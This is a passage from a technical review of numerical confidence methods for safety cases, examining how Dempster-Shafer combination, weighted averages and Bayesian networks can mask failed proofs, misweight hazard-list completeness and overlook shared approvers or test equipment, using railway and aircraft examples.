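Defenders reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both are right, only the tumor remains. Ordinary probability leads to the same conclusion. If each doctor instead moved one percentage point from the main diagnosis to uncertainty, the rule would give 49% each to meningitis and concussion and 1.5% to the tumor. Conflict this large also suggests that at least one source is unreliable, and the rule assumes that both are reliable. Daniel, in *Several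 Notes on Belief Combination*, lists the reliability and independence of sources, and the conflict between them, among the points people often misunderstand.

In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo questions the assumption that sources are independent. If an assessor enters the same test report twice, with a belief of 0.8 each time, Dempster's rule raises belief to 0.96 although the second entry adds no evidence. Where independence is doubtful, Cattaneo recommends finding the combinations with the least conflict and choosing the least specific of these, which is the one that assigns the least belief to particular answers.

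The defenders' reply is mathematically sound, but it requires more precision than assessors have. In the two-item example, the second item has a Confidence value of 0.95. Suppose it should have been one step lower, at 0.75, with the same ratio of belief to disbelief. Students made errors of this size when they repeated their own ratings. With the lower value, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.55 and a disbelief of 0.39 instead of 0.31 and 0.67, which reverses the verdict.

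Yager's rule also reverses the order, with a belief of 0.24 and a disbelief of 0.17, but its uncertainty of 0.60 is too high for a reader to rely on either. An analyst who prefers Dempster's rule can similarly caution readers by reporting the conflict next to the result. In a safety case, a conflict of 0.725 is a reason to find out why the two items disagree before combining them. One may describe an older version of the system, or the two may concern different claims grouped under one heading.

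## Hazard arguments in which the calculation hides a failed proof

A reader who looks at two contradictory items of evidence about one claim can see the problem. In an argument over twenty hazards, one proof may fail while the other nineteen succeed, and many readers will look only at the score for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway searched for arguments in which that score stays high after something important has gone wrong. They found such arguments for half of the techniques they examined, and other faults in three more.

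### Reproducing the examples and then changing them

They started with fifteen papers describing twelve techniques. For each technique, they recorded its inventors' claims and evidence, then tried to reproduce the published example. Where this worked, they changed a few inputs and checked whether the new result was believable. They reused the original structures, weights and rules as far as possible, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the technique.

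Some papers left out details needed to reproduce their examples. Denney and colleagues had not printed the parameters of their aircraft network, so Graydon and Holloway found suitable ones by trial and error. Cyra and Górski had not published their scaling functions, but they gave Graydon and Holloway access to the software. Two papers, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no example with enough numbers to reproduce. A third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, gave an example, but its claims were too unclear to vary sensibly. The other nine techniques each produced at least one result that Graydon and Holloway considered implausible.

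In six of the nine, good evidence in one part of the argument masks missing or contrary evidence in another. The other three have different faults. Nair and colleagues, for example, score a hazard log (a project's record of its hazards) partly on whether there is information about the staff's competence, so records showing that the staff are incompetent still raise the score.

A counterexample proves only that a technique can go wrong. It might still give sensible answers for most real arguments, but Graydon and Holloway leave that for the technique's supporters to show.

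### Twenty-one hazards and one useless proof

The fullest counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer scheme that Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee proposed in 2013. They call belief "sufficiency" and disbelief "insufficiency". Their example has two identified hazards, and the top claim is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all of them. A formal proof addresses one hazard, with belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1. A fault tree and some test results address the other, and Dempster's rule combines them into belief 0.815, disbelief 0.111 and uncertainty 0.074. The scheme then averages the values for the two hazards, which gives the top claim a belief of 0.807.

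Graydon and Holloway extend the list to 21 hazards. Each of the first twenty has its own proof, with the same three values as before, and the last keeps the fault tree and the tests. Belief in the top claim is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 0.815}{21} = 0.801$$

Now suppose that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what they wanted it to show. Belief in that hazard's elimination falls from 0.8 to 0.05, and disbelief rises to 0.9. Belief in the top claim becomes

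$$\frac{19 \times 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815}{21} = 0.765$$

In another variant, all twenty proofs are good, but hazard 21 has occurred far more often in the system's operating history than its limit of one in a million. Dempster's rule cuts belief in the claim about that hazard from 0.815 to 0.326. Because the average divides this fall by 21, the top claim still has a belief of 0.777.

The averaging step masks a failed proof. Each hazard has a slope of 1/21, so losing all the belief that a proof provides lowers belief in the top claim by only 0.8/21, or 0.038. Each additional hazard with a good proof makes a failed proof elsewhere harder to detect.

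The average is also the wrong calculation for this top claim, which covers every identified hazard and is false if the developers have not dealt with hazard 20. Belief in the claim therefore cannot exceed the lowest belief for any single hazard, which is 0.05 here, and its plausibility cannot exceed 0.10. The reported 0.765 is about fifteen times the maximum belief. If the hazards carry equal risk, the average is a useful estimate of how much of the total risk the developers have dealt with, but that is a different claim, and a system can score well on it even if the developers have not dealt with one of the hazards.

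Multiplying the beliefs would keep the score within the limit, but the product is 0.0006 with the bad proof and only 0.009 when every proof is good. Both scores are so low that a reader could not use them to tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

### The same hazards in a shorter list

Engineers have some freedom in deciding what counts as one hazard, so Graydon and Holloway merge hazards 1 to 19 into a single broad hazard in their last variant. The list now has three entries, but the system, its dangerous states and the evidence stay the same, including the bad proof for hazard 20. They report that belief in the top claim drops to 0.079.

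That figure is wrong because the calculation adds the beliefs for the three remaining hazards (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815 = 1.665) and divides by 21 instead of 3. The printed uncertainty of 0.868 shows the error, because none of the three hazards has an uncertainty above 0.1 and an average cannot exceed its largest input.

| Argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all evidence good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
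| 21 hazards, bad proof for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| 21 hazards, hazard 21 occurs too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| 3 hazards, bad proof, as printed | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| 3 hazards, bad proof, dividing by 3 | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

The correction weakens one of Graydon and Holloway's conclusions. Ayoub and colleagues never define a pass mark, but they reject one version of their argument because its uncertainty is very high compared with its belief. Graydon and Holloway apply the same test and find the long list acceptable and the short list unacceptable. With the correct figures, the short list also passes, since its uncertainty is only 0.075. This hardly helps the scheme, because the test leaves out disbelief, so an argument with 0.37 of its mass against the claim would pass.

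Even after the correction, the result depends on how people list the hazards. The same bad proof lowers confidence in the top claim by 0.036 in the long list and 0.25 in the short one, because its slope rises from 1/21 to 1/3. Analysts can cause this effect without redefining any hazard. Suppose they keep all 21 and add one intermediate claim that groups the first nineteen. Averaging within the group and then across the three branches gives proof 20 a slope of 1/3 and proof 1 a slope of 1/57. Proof 20 is now nineteen times as important as proof 1, although the two were equally important before the grouping.

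A leaf's measured importance can therefore depend on how the argument is divided. An analyst can easily test for this by merging or regrouping a few hazards, repeating the analysis and checking whether the ranking changes.

Graydon and Holloway found the same effect in a simpler technique, with no arithmetic error. Yamamoto's technique rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and takes weighted averages. In their variant, the top claim rests equally on two subclaims, that the engineers have identified all significant hazards and that they have dealt with each one. There are ten hazards, and the only evidence about the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control, which rates −1. Everything else rates 2. The top claim scores 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". Combining the first nine hazards into one lowers the score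 to 1.25, which rounds to "satisfied".

### Masking under other rules

In the network by Denney and colleagues, the aircraft's safety depends on a pitot probe, a sensor that measures airspeed. Graydon and Holloway suppose that the probe fails more often than the argument allows. The most likely rating for the top claim moves only from "high" to "medium", despite the known failure of a critical part. The change is small because the network again uses a weighted average, in which the probe's reliability has a quarter of the weight.

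Zeng, Lu and Zhong use a modified form of Dempster's rule in an argument about engine software with four safety requirements. With very strong evidence for all four, 98.8% of the belief in the top claim falls in the category "very high confidence". If the evidence for one requirement becomes very weak, the figure is still 97.3%. Dempster's rule is meant for combining several items of evidence about one claim, but here the evidence is about separate requirements, and meeting three of them is no reason to think the software meets the fourth.

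Cyra and Górski's rule for necessary premises has the opposite weakness, because it multiplies confidence values. Graydon and Holloway tested it on arguments with twenty hazards and every warrant certain. In one argument, the evidence was certain for nineteen hazards and almost absent for the twentieth. In another, the assessor was certain about four hazards, had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The software rated both "with very low confidence acceptable". A regulator who rejected the first argument because of this rating would also have to reject the second, more ordinary one.

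Some counterexamples are less convincing than others. Duan and colleagues analyze an airport x-ray machine that must not give people too much radiation. In one variant, a proof supports the control software but a failed test contradicts it. Belief that the software works falls to 0.49, while belief in the top claim falls only from 0.94 to 0.90. A separate timer interlock also supports the top claim, with a belief of about 0.81, so the small fall is reasonable if the interlock really can prevent an overdose on its own. The engineers should still find out why the test failed, which is Graydon and Holloway's main worry, but a high score gives a busy team an excuse not to.

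### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the masking examples by pointing out that their approach has reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates confidence. Reviewers would reject a subclaim with a confidence of 0.05 and repair the case, so the misleading 0.765 would never appear. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that their combination rules react weakly to one bad subclaim among many, and they regard the earlier review as the protection against this.

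This is a good answer to the fear that a regulator will approve a system because of a high average. It requires somebody to know that the proof is bad, but so does the counterexample, since otherwise nobody would have lowered the number.

It helps much less with sensitivity analysis. Once a case has passed review, all its leaves are strong, and the analyst calculates each loss by supposing that one leaf gives no support. In the argument with 21 hazards, losing proof 20 would lower the average by only 0.038, but if that proof failed, the reviewers would have to reject the whole argument. When the top claim is about every hazard, the reviewers are right, and the calculated loss understates how much the conclusion depends on the proof.

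Bloomfield and Rushby also expect the calculation to draw attention to subclaims that reviewers accept with less certainty than the rest. An average over many hazards does this poorly. If belief in one proof were 0.6 instead of 0.8, belief in the top claim would fall by less than 0.01, too little for a reader to notice without checking the list of leaf values, where the 0.6 would be obvious.

### Whether smaller pieces deserve less confidence

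The review also does not address the splitting objection, because a long list of hazards and a short one can be equally sound. In their reply to the objection, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from their own report, not the NASA study, in which average confidence rises from 72.5% to 90.9% when one subclaim is split into ten, each at 95%. They compare the split to dividing a test campaign into ten parts, each of which would justify less confidence than the whole.

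For the average to stay at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten pieces would have to fall from 95% to about 75%, and nothing in the method makes that happen. Suppose the campaign consists of failure-free tests that leave a 5% doubt about the system's reliability. With a perfect oracle and no other information, a tenth of those tests would leave a doubt of $0.05^{1/10}$, or about 74%. Each piece would then justify 26% confidence, and the average of the ten pieces and the weak subclaim, which is the confidence in the parent claim, would drop from 72.5% to 28% even though the test results are the same.

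The comparison also fails for hazards, because splitting a hazard divides the claim as well as the evidence. If assessors are 95% confident that the developers have eliminated every dangerous state within a broad hazard, they must be at least 95% confident about any group of those states. Splitting the hazard into such groups therefore leaves the average at 90.9% or raises it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's weighting by share of risk works better. If the merged hazard in Ayoub and colleagues' scheme keeps its parts' combined weight of 19/21, belief in the top claim is 0.765 for both lists. Graydon and Holloway, who had considered this, note that in the papers they reviewed, every example with hazard weights used equal ones, and that the papers offered no other guidance. Real hazards differ in how often they lead to accidents and how bad those accidents are, so equal weights are rarely right.

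Weighting the hazards by risk fixes the splitting problem but not the masking, because the failed proof still lowers the result by only 0.036. The weights are also judgments, so a sensitivity analysis should vary them along with the evidence. If hazard 20 had a third of the risk instead of 1/21, its proof would be seven times as important.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

Faults in a Bayesian network's tables can also make an essential item look unimportant. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng build their networks by repeating a standard pattern for each reasoning step. Their example is a small argument that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The network also has a variable for whether the hazard list is complete.

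An assessor who is 90% confident that the developers have eliminated both hazards, and 85% confident that the hazard list is complete, gets 89.460% confidence from the network in the top claim that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in completeness. Confidence in the top claim rises to 89.996% when they set it to 99.9%, and falls to 86.404% when they set it to 0.1%. An assessor who is almost sure that the list has gaps would therefore still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

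The slope for completeness is 0.036, compared with 0.994 for the elimination of A and B. A tornado graph would rank the completeness of the hazard list low, and a project manager might reasonably conclude that looking for more hazards was a waste of money.

This result comes from one table, in which the list's completeness affects the top claim only through whether the premises are adequate. If the list is complete, the premises are always adequate. If it is incomplete, they are adequate with probability 0.8 when the missing information is obtainable and 1 when it is not. A gap in the list can therefore remove at most a fifth of the confidence, and it removes none if nobody could have found the missing hazard. A hazard that nobody could have found can still kill people, though the table might be a fair way to judge whether the engineers did their job. Zhao and colleagues call the table "very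 arbitrary" and suggest that experts and stakeholders discuss it in practice.

The printed inputs also do not match the results. They give an 85% probability that missing hazard information is obtainable, but the reported results follow only from 20%. With 85%, the top claim would range from 74.7% to 90.0%. That range is about four times as wide as the reported one, but 74.7% is still far too high for a system whose hazard analysis nobody believes.

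Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in completeness. This gives 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% for the original example and 89.9% when confidence in completeness is 99.9%. They misstate the lowest confidence in completeness as 0.01% and get 0.009%. The correct value, 0.1%, gives 0.09%. They add that reviewers would have rejected an argument with such a weak side-claim anyway.

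The network and the multiplier differ in one number, which neither asks for directly. Let $c$ be confidence that the list is complete, $h$ confidence that the system is safe if it is, and $r$ confidence that the system is safe if it is not. Then

$$\text{confidence in the top claim} = c\,h + (1-c)\,r$$

and the slope for completeness is $h - r$. Here $h$ is 0.9. Multiplying by the side-claim sets $r$ to zero, while the reported network sets it to 0.864, almost as high as $h$.

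| Calculation | $r$ | Top claim at $c$ = 0.1% | Top claim at $c$ = 85% | Top claim at $c$ = 99.9% | Slope for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, as reported | 0.864 | 86.4% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.036 |
| Network, with the printed inputs | 0.747 | 74.7% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 0.153 |
| Even chance if the list is incomplete | 0.5 | 50.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 0.4 |
| Multiplying by the side-claim | 0 | 0.09% | 76.5% | 89.9% | 0.9 |

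Setting $r$ to zero is cautious but rarely realistic, because many systems with an incomplete hazard list never have an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby use a sum of the same form elsewhere in their report to estimate a system's risk when the whole assurance argument may be wrong. Using it for side-claims would also require experts to estimate how likely the system is to be safe if the hazard list has a gap, and their estimate would determine how much the list's completeness matters.

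A low slope can be correct. If past projects showed that the hazards that engineers miss are nearly always trivial, $r$ would be close to $h$, and the list would matter little. But when a node that experienced engineers consider essential has a slope near zero, an analyst should look for a fault in the model before telling anyone to ignore the node.

Sometimes the calculation omits the node. In the x-ray example, Duan and colleagues record the completeness of the list of causes as context, a part of the diagram to which their method assigns no number, so completeness has a slope of exactly zero.

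A model can also leave out a relationship between its inputs. The manual of SERENE, a European project on Bayesian networks for safety, includes a small network that derives safety from the frequency and severity of failures. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In one, the most common failure is the mildest, and in the other it is the most severe. The expected harm differs by a factor of about a million, but the network gives both systems the same result. It does not record which frequency goes with which severity, and changing any single input would not reveal this omission.

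### Giving up the numbers

The "even chance" row in the table comes from a formula that its inventors advise against using. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, take the NASA criticism as one reason to drop numerical confidence. They rate each leaf as true, false or uncertain. Assessors can rate a leaf true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong or they can justify treating it as an assumption. Knowledge is strong when the evidence points clearly one way and comes from trusted sources and methods. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim above it is uncertain, whatever its other support.

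Their example is a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. Its hit rate matched that of human experts looking at the same images, and the assessors trusted those results. However, experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Nobody had ruled out this defeater, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remained uncertain.

The same rules would handle the bad proof sensibly, because Hazard 20 and the top claim would both be uncertain whether the list had 21 entries or three. But the method cannot rank anything. One doubtful leaf has the same effect as ten, and resolving nine of the ten still leaves the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument while any uncertainty remains. They give the numerical version only to show that a sensitivity analysis is possible,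 and warn that it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their own method on real cases.

This is a serious loss for a team with several weak spots and a limited budget. As a compromise, the team can use the three values to decide whether the argument holds, and use numbers only to choose which doubtful leaf to work on next.

### Evidence from people who write and review safety cases

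Counterexamples show how a technique can go wrong, but not whether it helps real assessors. Nair and colleagues, who invented the hazard-log questions, presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway give this little weight, because people often tell researchers what they seem to want to hear and the experts had no data on how accurate the technique was. The 13 favorable answers show that the idea appeals to some professionals, which matters for adoption, but not that it makes assessments more accurate.

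For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on assurance cases for real systems about how they assess confidence. The most common methods were having colleagues review the case, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The practitioners preferred methods without numbers and had concerns about numerical ones. The barriers they mentioned to assessing confidence by any method included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

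The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the whole field. Practitioners' preference for a method does not make it accurate, and reviews by colleagues can also miss problems. Still, the practitioners' doubts about trustworthiness match what Graydon and Holloway found by recalculating examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this skepticism and give historical examples for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. Both words and numbers can hide what people disagree about or don't know, so neither example settles which method a safety assessor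 should use.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that could provide better evidence:

- **Repeatability.** Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, since a technique that always answered "medium" would pass.
- **Stability.** Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar confidence. Ayoub and colleagues' average fails a small version of this test when the hazard list changes.
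- **Prediction.** Systems with higher confidence scores should have fewer accidents. This is the most valuable test and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

Cyra and Górski's earlier student experiment bears only partly on repeatability, because it compared students with themselves and not with each other.

The more recent *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) covers part of the stability test. It introduces Certus, a method in which assessors describe their belief in phrases such as "very high" and write explicit rules for how belief passes up the argument. Diemert examines how results change as arguments become deeper or broader, how sensitive they are to changes, and whether the method scales to large cases, then applies it to a case study. These are useful checks on the calculation, and the deeper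 and broader arguments resemble the changes that caused problems for Ayoub and colleagues. Testing repeatability would require several assessors to score the same case independently, and testing prediction would require accident records.

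## A railway argument whose evidence shares people and equipment

The bad proof for hazard 20 damaged one branch of its argument, but a fault in something that many items of evidence share can damage several. Such an incident prompted the work of Hobbs and colleagues. After a safety case was issued, somebody found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that used the equipment, and the argument relied on those tests in many places.

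An argument tree has no links between leaves in different branches, so the diagram could not show how much other evidence was affected. Problems with people can spread in the same way. If an engineer turns out to lack training, that engineer's other tests come into doubt, and so do other approvals by whoever accepted the faulty test.

Hobbs and colleagues want to find such weaknesses before anyone issues the safety case. Their analysis might show, for example, that confidence in the top claim would fall sharply if John Smith could not operate device Y properly. The company could then check Smith's competence or ask another engineer to check the work.

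### A train controller with tagged evidence

The example is a fictional system that helps drive a train. It reads the train's speed, its position and its movement authority, which is its latest permission to proceed. It uses these and the shape of the track ahead to calculate what the train should do, then advises the driver and applies power or brakes where appropriate. An independent monitor repeats the calculation more coarsely and stops the train if it detects an unsafe command. A stopped train can be a hazard to other trains, so the safety case must also show that the main calculation is reliable.

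The argument has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 evidence nodes. Its top claim rests on a strong safety culture, rigorous engineering and monitoring in service. Hobbs and colleagues borrowed this structure from an existing framework for autonomous vehicles, so they did not design it to suit their method.

They then tagged the evidence nodes with facts that the diagram leaves out:

- who produced the evidence and who approved it
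- the serial numbers of any equipment used
- when the author submitted the document and when the approver signed it
- how long and how formal the document is
- whether the approver reviewed the content or only confirmed that the authors had followed the right process.

### From a quick approval to the top claim

A program searches the tags for suspicious patterns. Hobbs and colleagues list three: a document that nobody approved, an approval that came too soon after submission, and many approvals by one person in a short time. When the program finds a suspect approver, it lowers confidence in everything else that person approved and recalculates confidence in the top claim.

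In the example, Jane Green approved a 29-page verification report 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission. The program issued a warning because, under its rule, a full review would take longer. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on all these approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Hobbs and colleagues say they compare ratios, so a confidence of 0.9 would presumably fall to 0.29.

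The warning is weak evidence that Jane Green was careless, because three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page, which many competent reviewers would find sufficient. The calculation measures how much the safety case depends on her, but not how likely she is to have been careless.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe searching for a device that many tests share, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. This kind of search is needed for the original incident, because a device can drift out of calibration without affecting the approval times. A program can test every name and serial number in the safety case as easily as only the suspicious ones.

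### Five reports and one approver

A smaller example shows why changing one leaf at a time misses the problem. Suppose a top claim requires that five verification reports all be sound, confidence in each report is 0.95, and one person approved them all. Multiplying the confidences gives the following results.

| Change | Top-claim confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | |
| One report lowered to 0.75 | 0.611 | 21% |
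| All five reports lowered to 0.75 | 0.237 | 69% |

A tornado graph of the five reports would have five equal bars, and none would show the 69% fall. Lowering confidence in any one report multiplies confidence in the top claim by the same factor, 0.75/0.95. An analyst could therefore estimate the fall from the individual results, but would need the tags to know which results to combine.

Shared factors matter in a different way when one report is meant to back up another. Suppose either of two reports is enough to establish a claim, and confidence in each is again 0.95. Multiplying the two doubts gives a 0.25% doubt in the claim. Lowering confidence in one report to 0.75 raises this to 1.25%, and lowering both raises it to 6.25%. The combined increase is three times the sum of the two separate increases, so adding up one-at-a-time results would understate the effect of a factor that weakens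 both reports.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already adjusts failure probabilities for groups of components together. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes how analysts assess a component that failed because of poor practice at a plant. They raise that component's failure probability and the probability that the same cause disables the others in its redundant group. Plant operators often respond by testing the other components and showing that they work. The NRC does not accept this as proof that the failure was isolated, because a poor maintenance process could have affected any of them.

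The regulator limits these changes to redundant components in one group, while Hobbs and colleagues follow a shared factor through the whole argument. But the regulator has much better data. Analysts estimate how often components fail together from the NRC's database of common-cause failures, which goes back to 1980. Nobody has a comparable record of how often a careless approver's reports turn out to be wrong.

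### The approver as a parent in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent the shared approver directly. The approver's competence becomes a variable, with an arrow to each of the five reports. Suppose a report is sound with probability 0.95 if the approver is competent and 0.75 if not, and that once competence is known, the reports are independent. If $r$ is the probability that the approver is competent, then

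$$\text{top-claim confidence} = r \times 0.95^5 + (1-r) \times 0.75^5 = 0.774\,r + 0.237\,(1-r)$$

The two numbers on the right are the results before and after lowering all five reports. Hobbs and colleagues' method therefore already calculates most of the values used in the network, and the only new input is $r$. The same approach works for any combination rule that calculates confidence from the bottom up. The analyst runs the whole calculation once for each state of the shared factor and takes a weighted average. Ten shared factors with two states each would require 1,024 runs, which a computer can easily handle.

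With $r$ at 0.9, top-claim confidence is 0.72. Suppose the program warns about a quick approval, and that incompetent approvers trigger such warnings twice as often as competent ones. The probability that the approver is incompetent rises from 10% to 18%, and top-claim confidence drops by 6%, to 0.68. If the approver were definitely incompetent, it would drop by 69%. That potential drop makes the approver's competence worth checking, but 6% is a better estimate of how much the warning itself should lower confidence.

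In the network, a finding about one report also changes confidence in the others. If somebody finds a serious mistake in one report, the probability that the approver is not competent rises from 10% to 36%. Confidence that the other four reports are all sound then drops from 76% to 64% without anyone rechecking them, whereas in an ordinary tree it would not change.

Lowering the confidence in every leaf and multiplying also assumes, in a way that is easy to overlook, that the leaves fail independently, as when a careless approver makes unrelated mistakes in different reports. Suppose instead that all five reports rely on one device, which has a 79% chance of being correctly calibrated and gives worthless results otherwise. If confidence in each report is 0.95 when the device is good, it is again about 0.75 once doubt about the device is included. Confidence in the top claim is now 0.79 ×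 0.774, or 0.61, which is only 21% below 0.774. Lowering the five leaves separately would count the doubt about the device five times and give a fall of 69%.

Using five different approvers could slightly lower confidence in the top claim. If each had a 90% chance of being competent, confidence would be 0.70 instead of 0.72, because all five reports have to be sound and each extra approver is another person who might be incompetent. However, discovering that one approver was careless would cast doubt on one report rather than five. When two reports back each other up, separate approvers raise confidence, reducing the doubt from 0.85% to 0.49%.

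### A second reading from the same instrument

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann use a similar network to compare repeated tests using one instrument with tests using two. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one gives a positive result with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is.

Suppose a claim starts at 50% confidence, each instrument is reliable with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one gives positive results half the time. One positive result raises confidence to 95%. A second raises it to 97.4% if it comes from the same instrument and to 99.7% if it comes from a separate one, so using the same instrument twice leaves almost ten times as much doubt.

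Bovens and Hartmann also find cases in which the single instrument is better, because two matching results make it less likely that the instrument is answering at random. In their model this happens only when the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable. Nobody should build a safety case on such an instrument, so engineers can generally assume that a second device gives stronger evidence than a second reading from the first.

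### Shared sources in a Dempster-Shafer model

Dempster's rule would count two readings from one instrument as separate support, as it would a test report entered twice. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* defines independence as having no overlap in the underlying evidence, and recommends averaging when sources overlap. If two assessments are identical, averaging returns the same assessment, and so does Cattaneo's rule for dependent sources. Both methods may be too cautious for two different tests on one device, since the second test can catch faults that the first missed.

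Averaging also does not record what the sources have in common, so if the device turns out to be faulty, the analyst still has to find every affected leaf. A better model would give the device its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and connect it to each test, much like the common parent in a Bayesian network. *Towards a compositional semantics* leaves this for future work.

Belief functions have the advantage here of separating missing support from contrary evidence, as in the braking example. If belief in each of the five reports falls from 0.95 to 0.75, with the remainder left as uncertainty, belief in the top claim falls from 0.774 to 0.237, but its plausibility stays at 1. The remedy in that case is to review the reports again, whereas failed tests on a recalibrated device would lower plausibility and call for repairs to the train controller.

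Auditors face a similar problem when one piece of evidence supports several claims about a company's accounts. *Structural Analysis of Audit Evidence Using Belief Functions* (Srivastava and Lu, 2002) gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm what they owe. The replies support the claim that the debts exist with a belief of 0.8, and the claim that the company has valued them correctly with a belief of 0.6. The account balance is right only if both claims hold. Treating the replies as two independent items of evidence gives a belief of 0.48 that the balance is right, while treating them as one shared item gives 0.6.

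The difference was much smaller in a full audit model for a health care organization. When Srivastava and Lu replaced its shared evidence with separate independent items, belief in the claims fell by less than 3%. They concluded that auditors could use the simpler tree that results.

This is reasonable for calculating overall belief, but not for sensitivity analysis. In the network with five reports, ignoring the shared approver changes top-claim confidence only from 0.72 to 0.70, also about 3%. But the tree would not show that one person's carelessness could reduce that confidence to 0.24.

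### Whether ratios solve the problem of inaccurate inputs

Hobbs and colleagues compare ratios because they expect the original confidence values to be inaccurate. Comparing ratios partly solves this problem for a claim that needs all its evidence, because multiplying the confidence in each of $n$ reports by a factor $q$ multiplies their product by $q^n$, whatever the original values were. If $q$ is below 1, the product falls by the same percentage for five reports at 0.85 as for five at 0.95.

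This works only if the analyst also applies the doubt as a ratio. Lowering the reports to a fixed 0.75 reduces the top claim by 69% if they start at 0.95, but by 47% if they start at 0.85.

Ratios also depend on the inputs when other evidence can support the same claim. Suppose a report with confidence 0.95 and a separate analysis each support a claim under the product of doubts, and the analyst halves confidence in the report. Confidence in the claim falls by 5% if confidence in the other analysis is 0.9, and by 24% if it is 0.5. Hobbs and colleagues use noisy-OR for evidence of this kind, so inaccurate inputs can still distort their ratios.

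The imposed doubt is an input, and it can affect the result more than any other. The table shows how far confidence in the top claim falls when every report by one approver loses the same share of its confidence and the claim requires all of those reports.

| Cut in each report | Fall with 5 reports | Fall with 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |

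Hobbs and colleagues do not say how far they lowered confidence in Jane Green's reports. Under the confidence product, a fall of 67.68% could come from cutting confidence in five reports by 20% each or in twenty reports by 5.5% each. Their argument is more complicated than a single product, but the same uncertainty applies. Without the size of the cut, readers cannot tell whether the safety case is fragile or the test was severe. Reporting the fall to two decimal places is also hard to reconcile with their own warning about spurious precision.

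Ranking the shared factors is safer than relying on the size of any one fall in confidence, provided every factor gets the same cut. If the claim needs all the evidence, the ranking depends only on how many reports share each factor, so an analyst could get it by counting. The calculation adds information when the argument has backups or unequal link strengths, because a device used in only two tests may then matter more than an approver of ten reports. Analysts should repeat the calculation with a small, medium and large cut and check that the same factors stay at the top.

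### What the tags can miss

The train controller is fictional, and so are its approvals and their times. The example shows that the program can find a weakness in the tags, but it doesn't show how often real safety cases have such weaknesses or whether fixing them prevents accidents. Hobbs and colleagues say the next step is to use a real safety case, preferably a larger one. The six published cases that Diemert and Weber counted have an average of 370 nodes, including 110 items of evidence, compared with 105 nodes and 42 items of evidence here.

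Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to enter the tags by hand, especially the dates and times. In practice, they expect software to collect the tags from the system where a company stores its documents. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes a similar record for arguments that engineers draft with generative AI. It would show which evidence supports each claim, who approved or changed the argument, and which version of the AI model wrote the draft. The model version would be a useful tag because a flaw in one model could affect every part of an argument it drafted.

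People can also defeat the checks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an approver who doesn't want to read a report can wait a couple of days and then sign it. The timing check would find nothing wrong, but it might flag a conscientious reviewer who read the report immediately. Changing all of an approver's reports together still works, because it needs only the approver's name. This is another reason to test every shared name and device, even if the program has found nothing suspicious.

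The list of possible tags has no obvious stopping point. Hobbs and colleagues ask whether it should include the supplier of each device, and then the suppliers of that device's components. Some shared factors aren't in any company record. Two teams with different equipment and different approvers might both assume that the rails are dry, just as several evaluations of an AI system might share an assumption about how it behaves under test. The program can find such a connection only if somebody has noticed the assumption and recorded it against each item of evidence.

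## A frontier AI argument about cyber misuse

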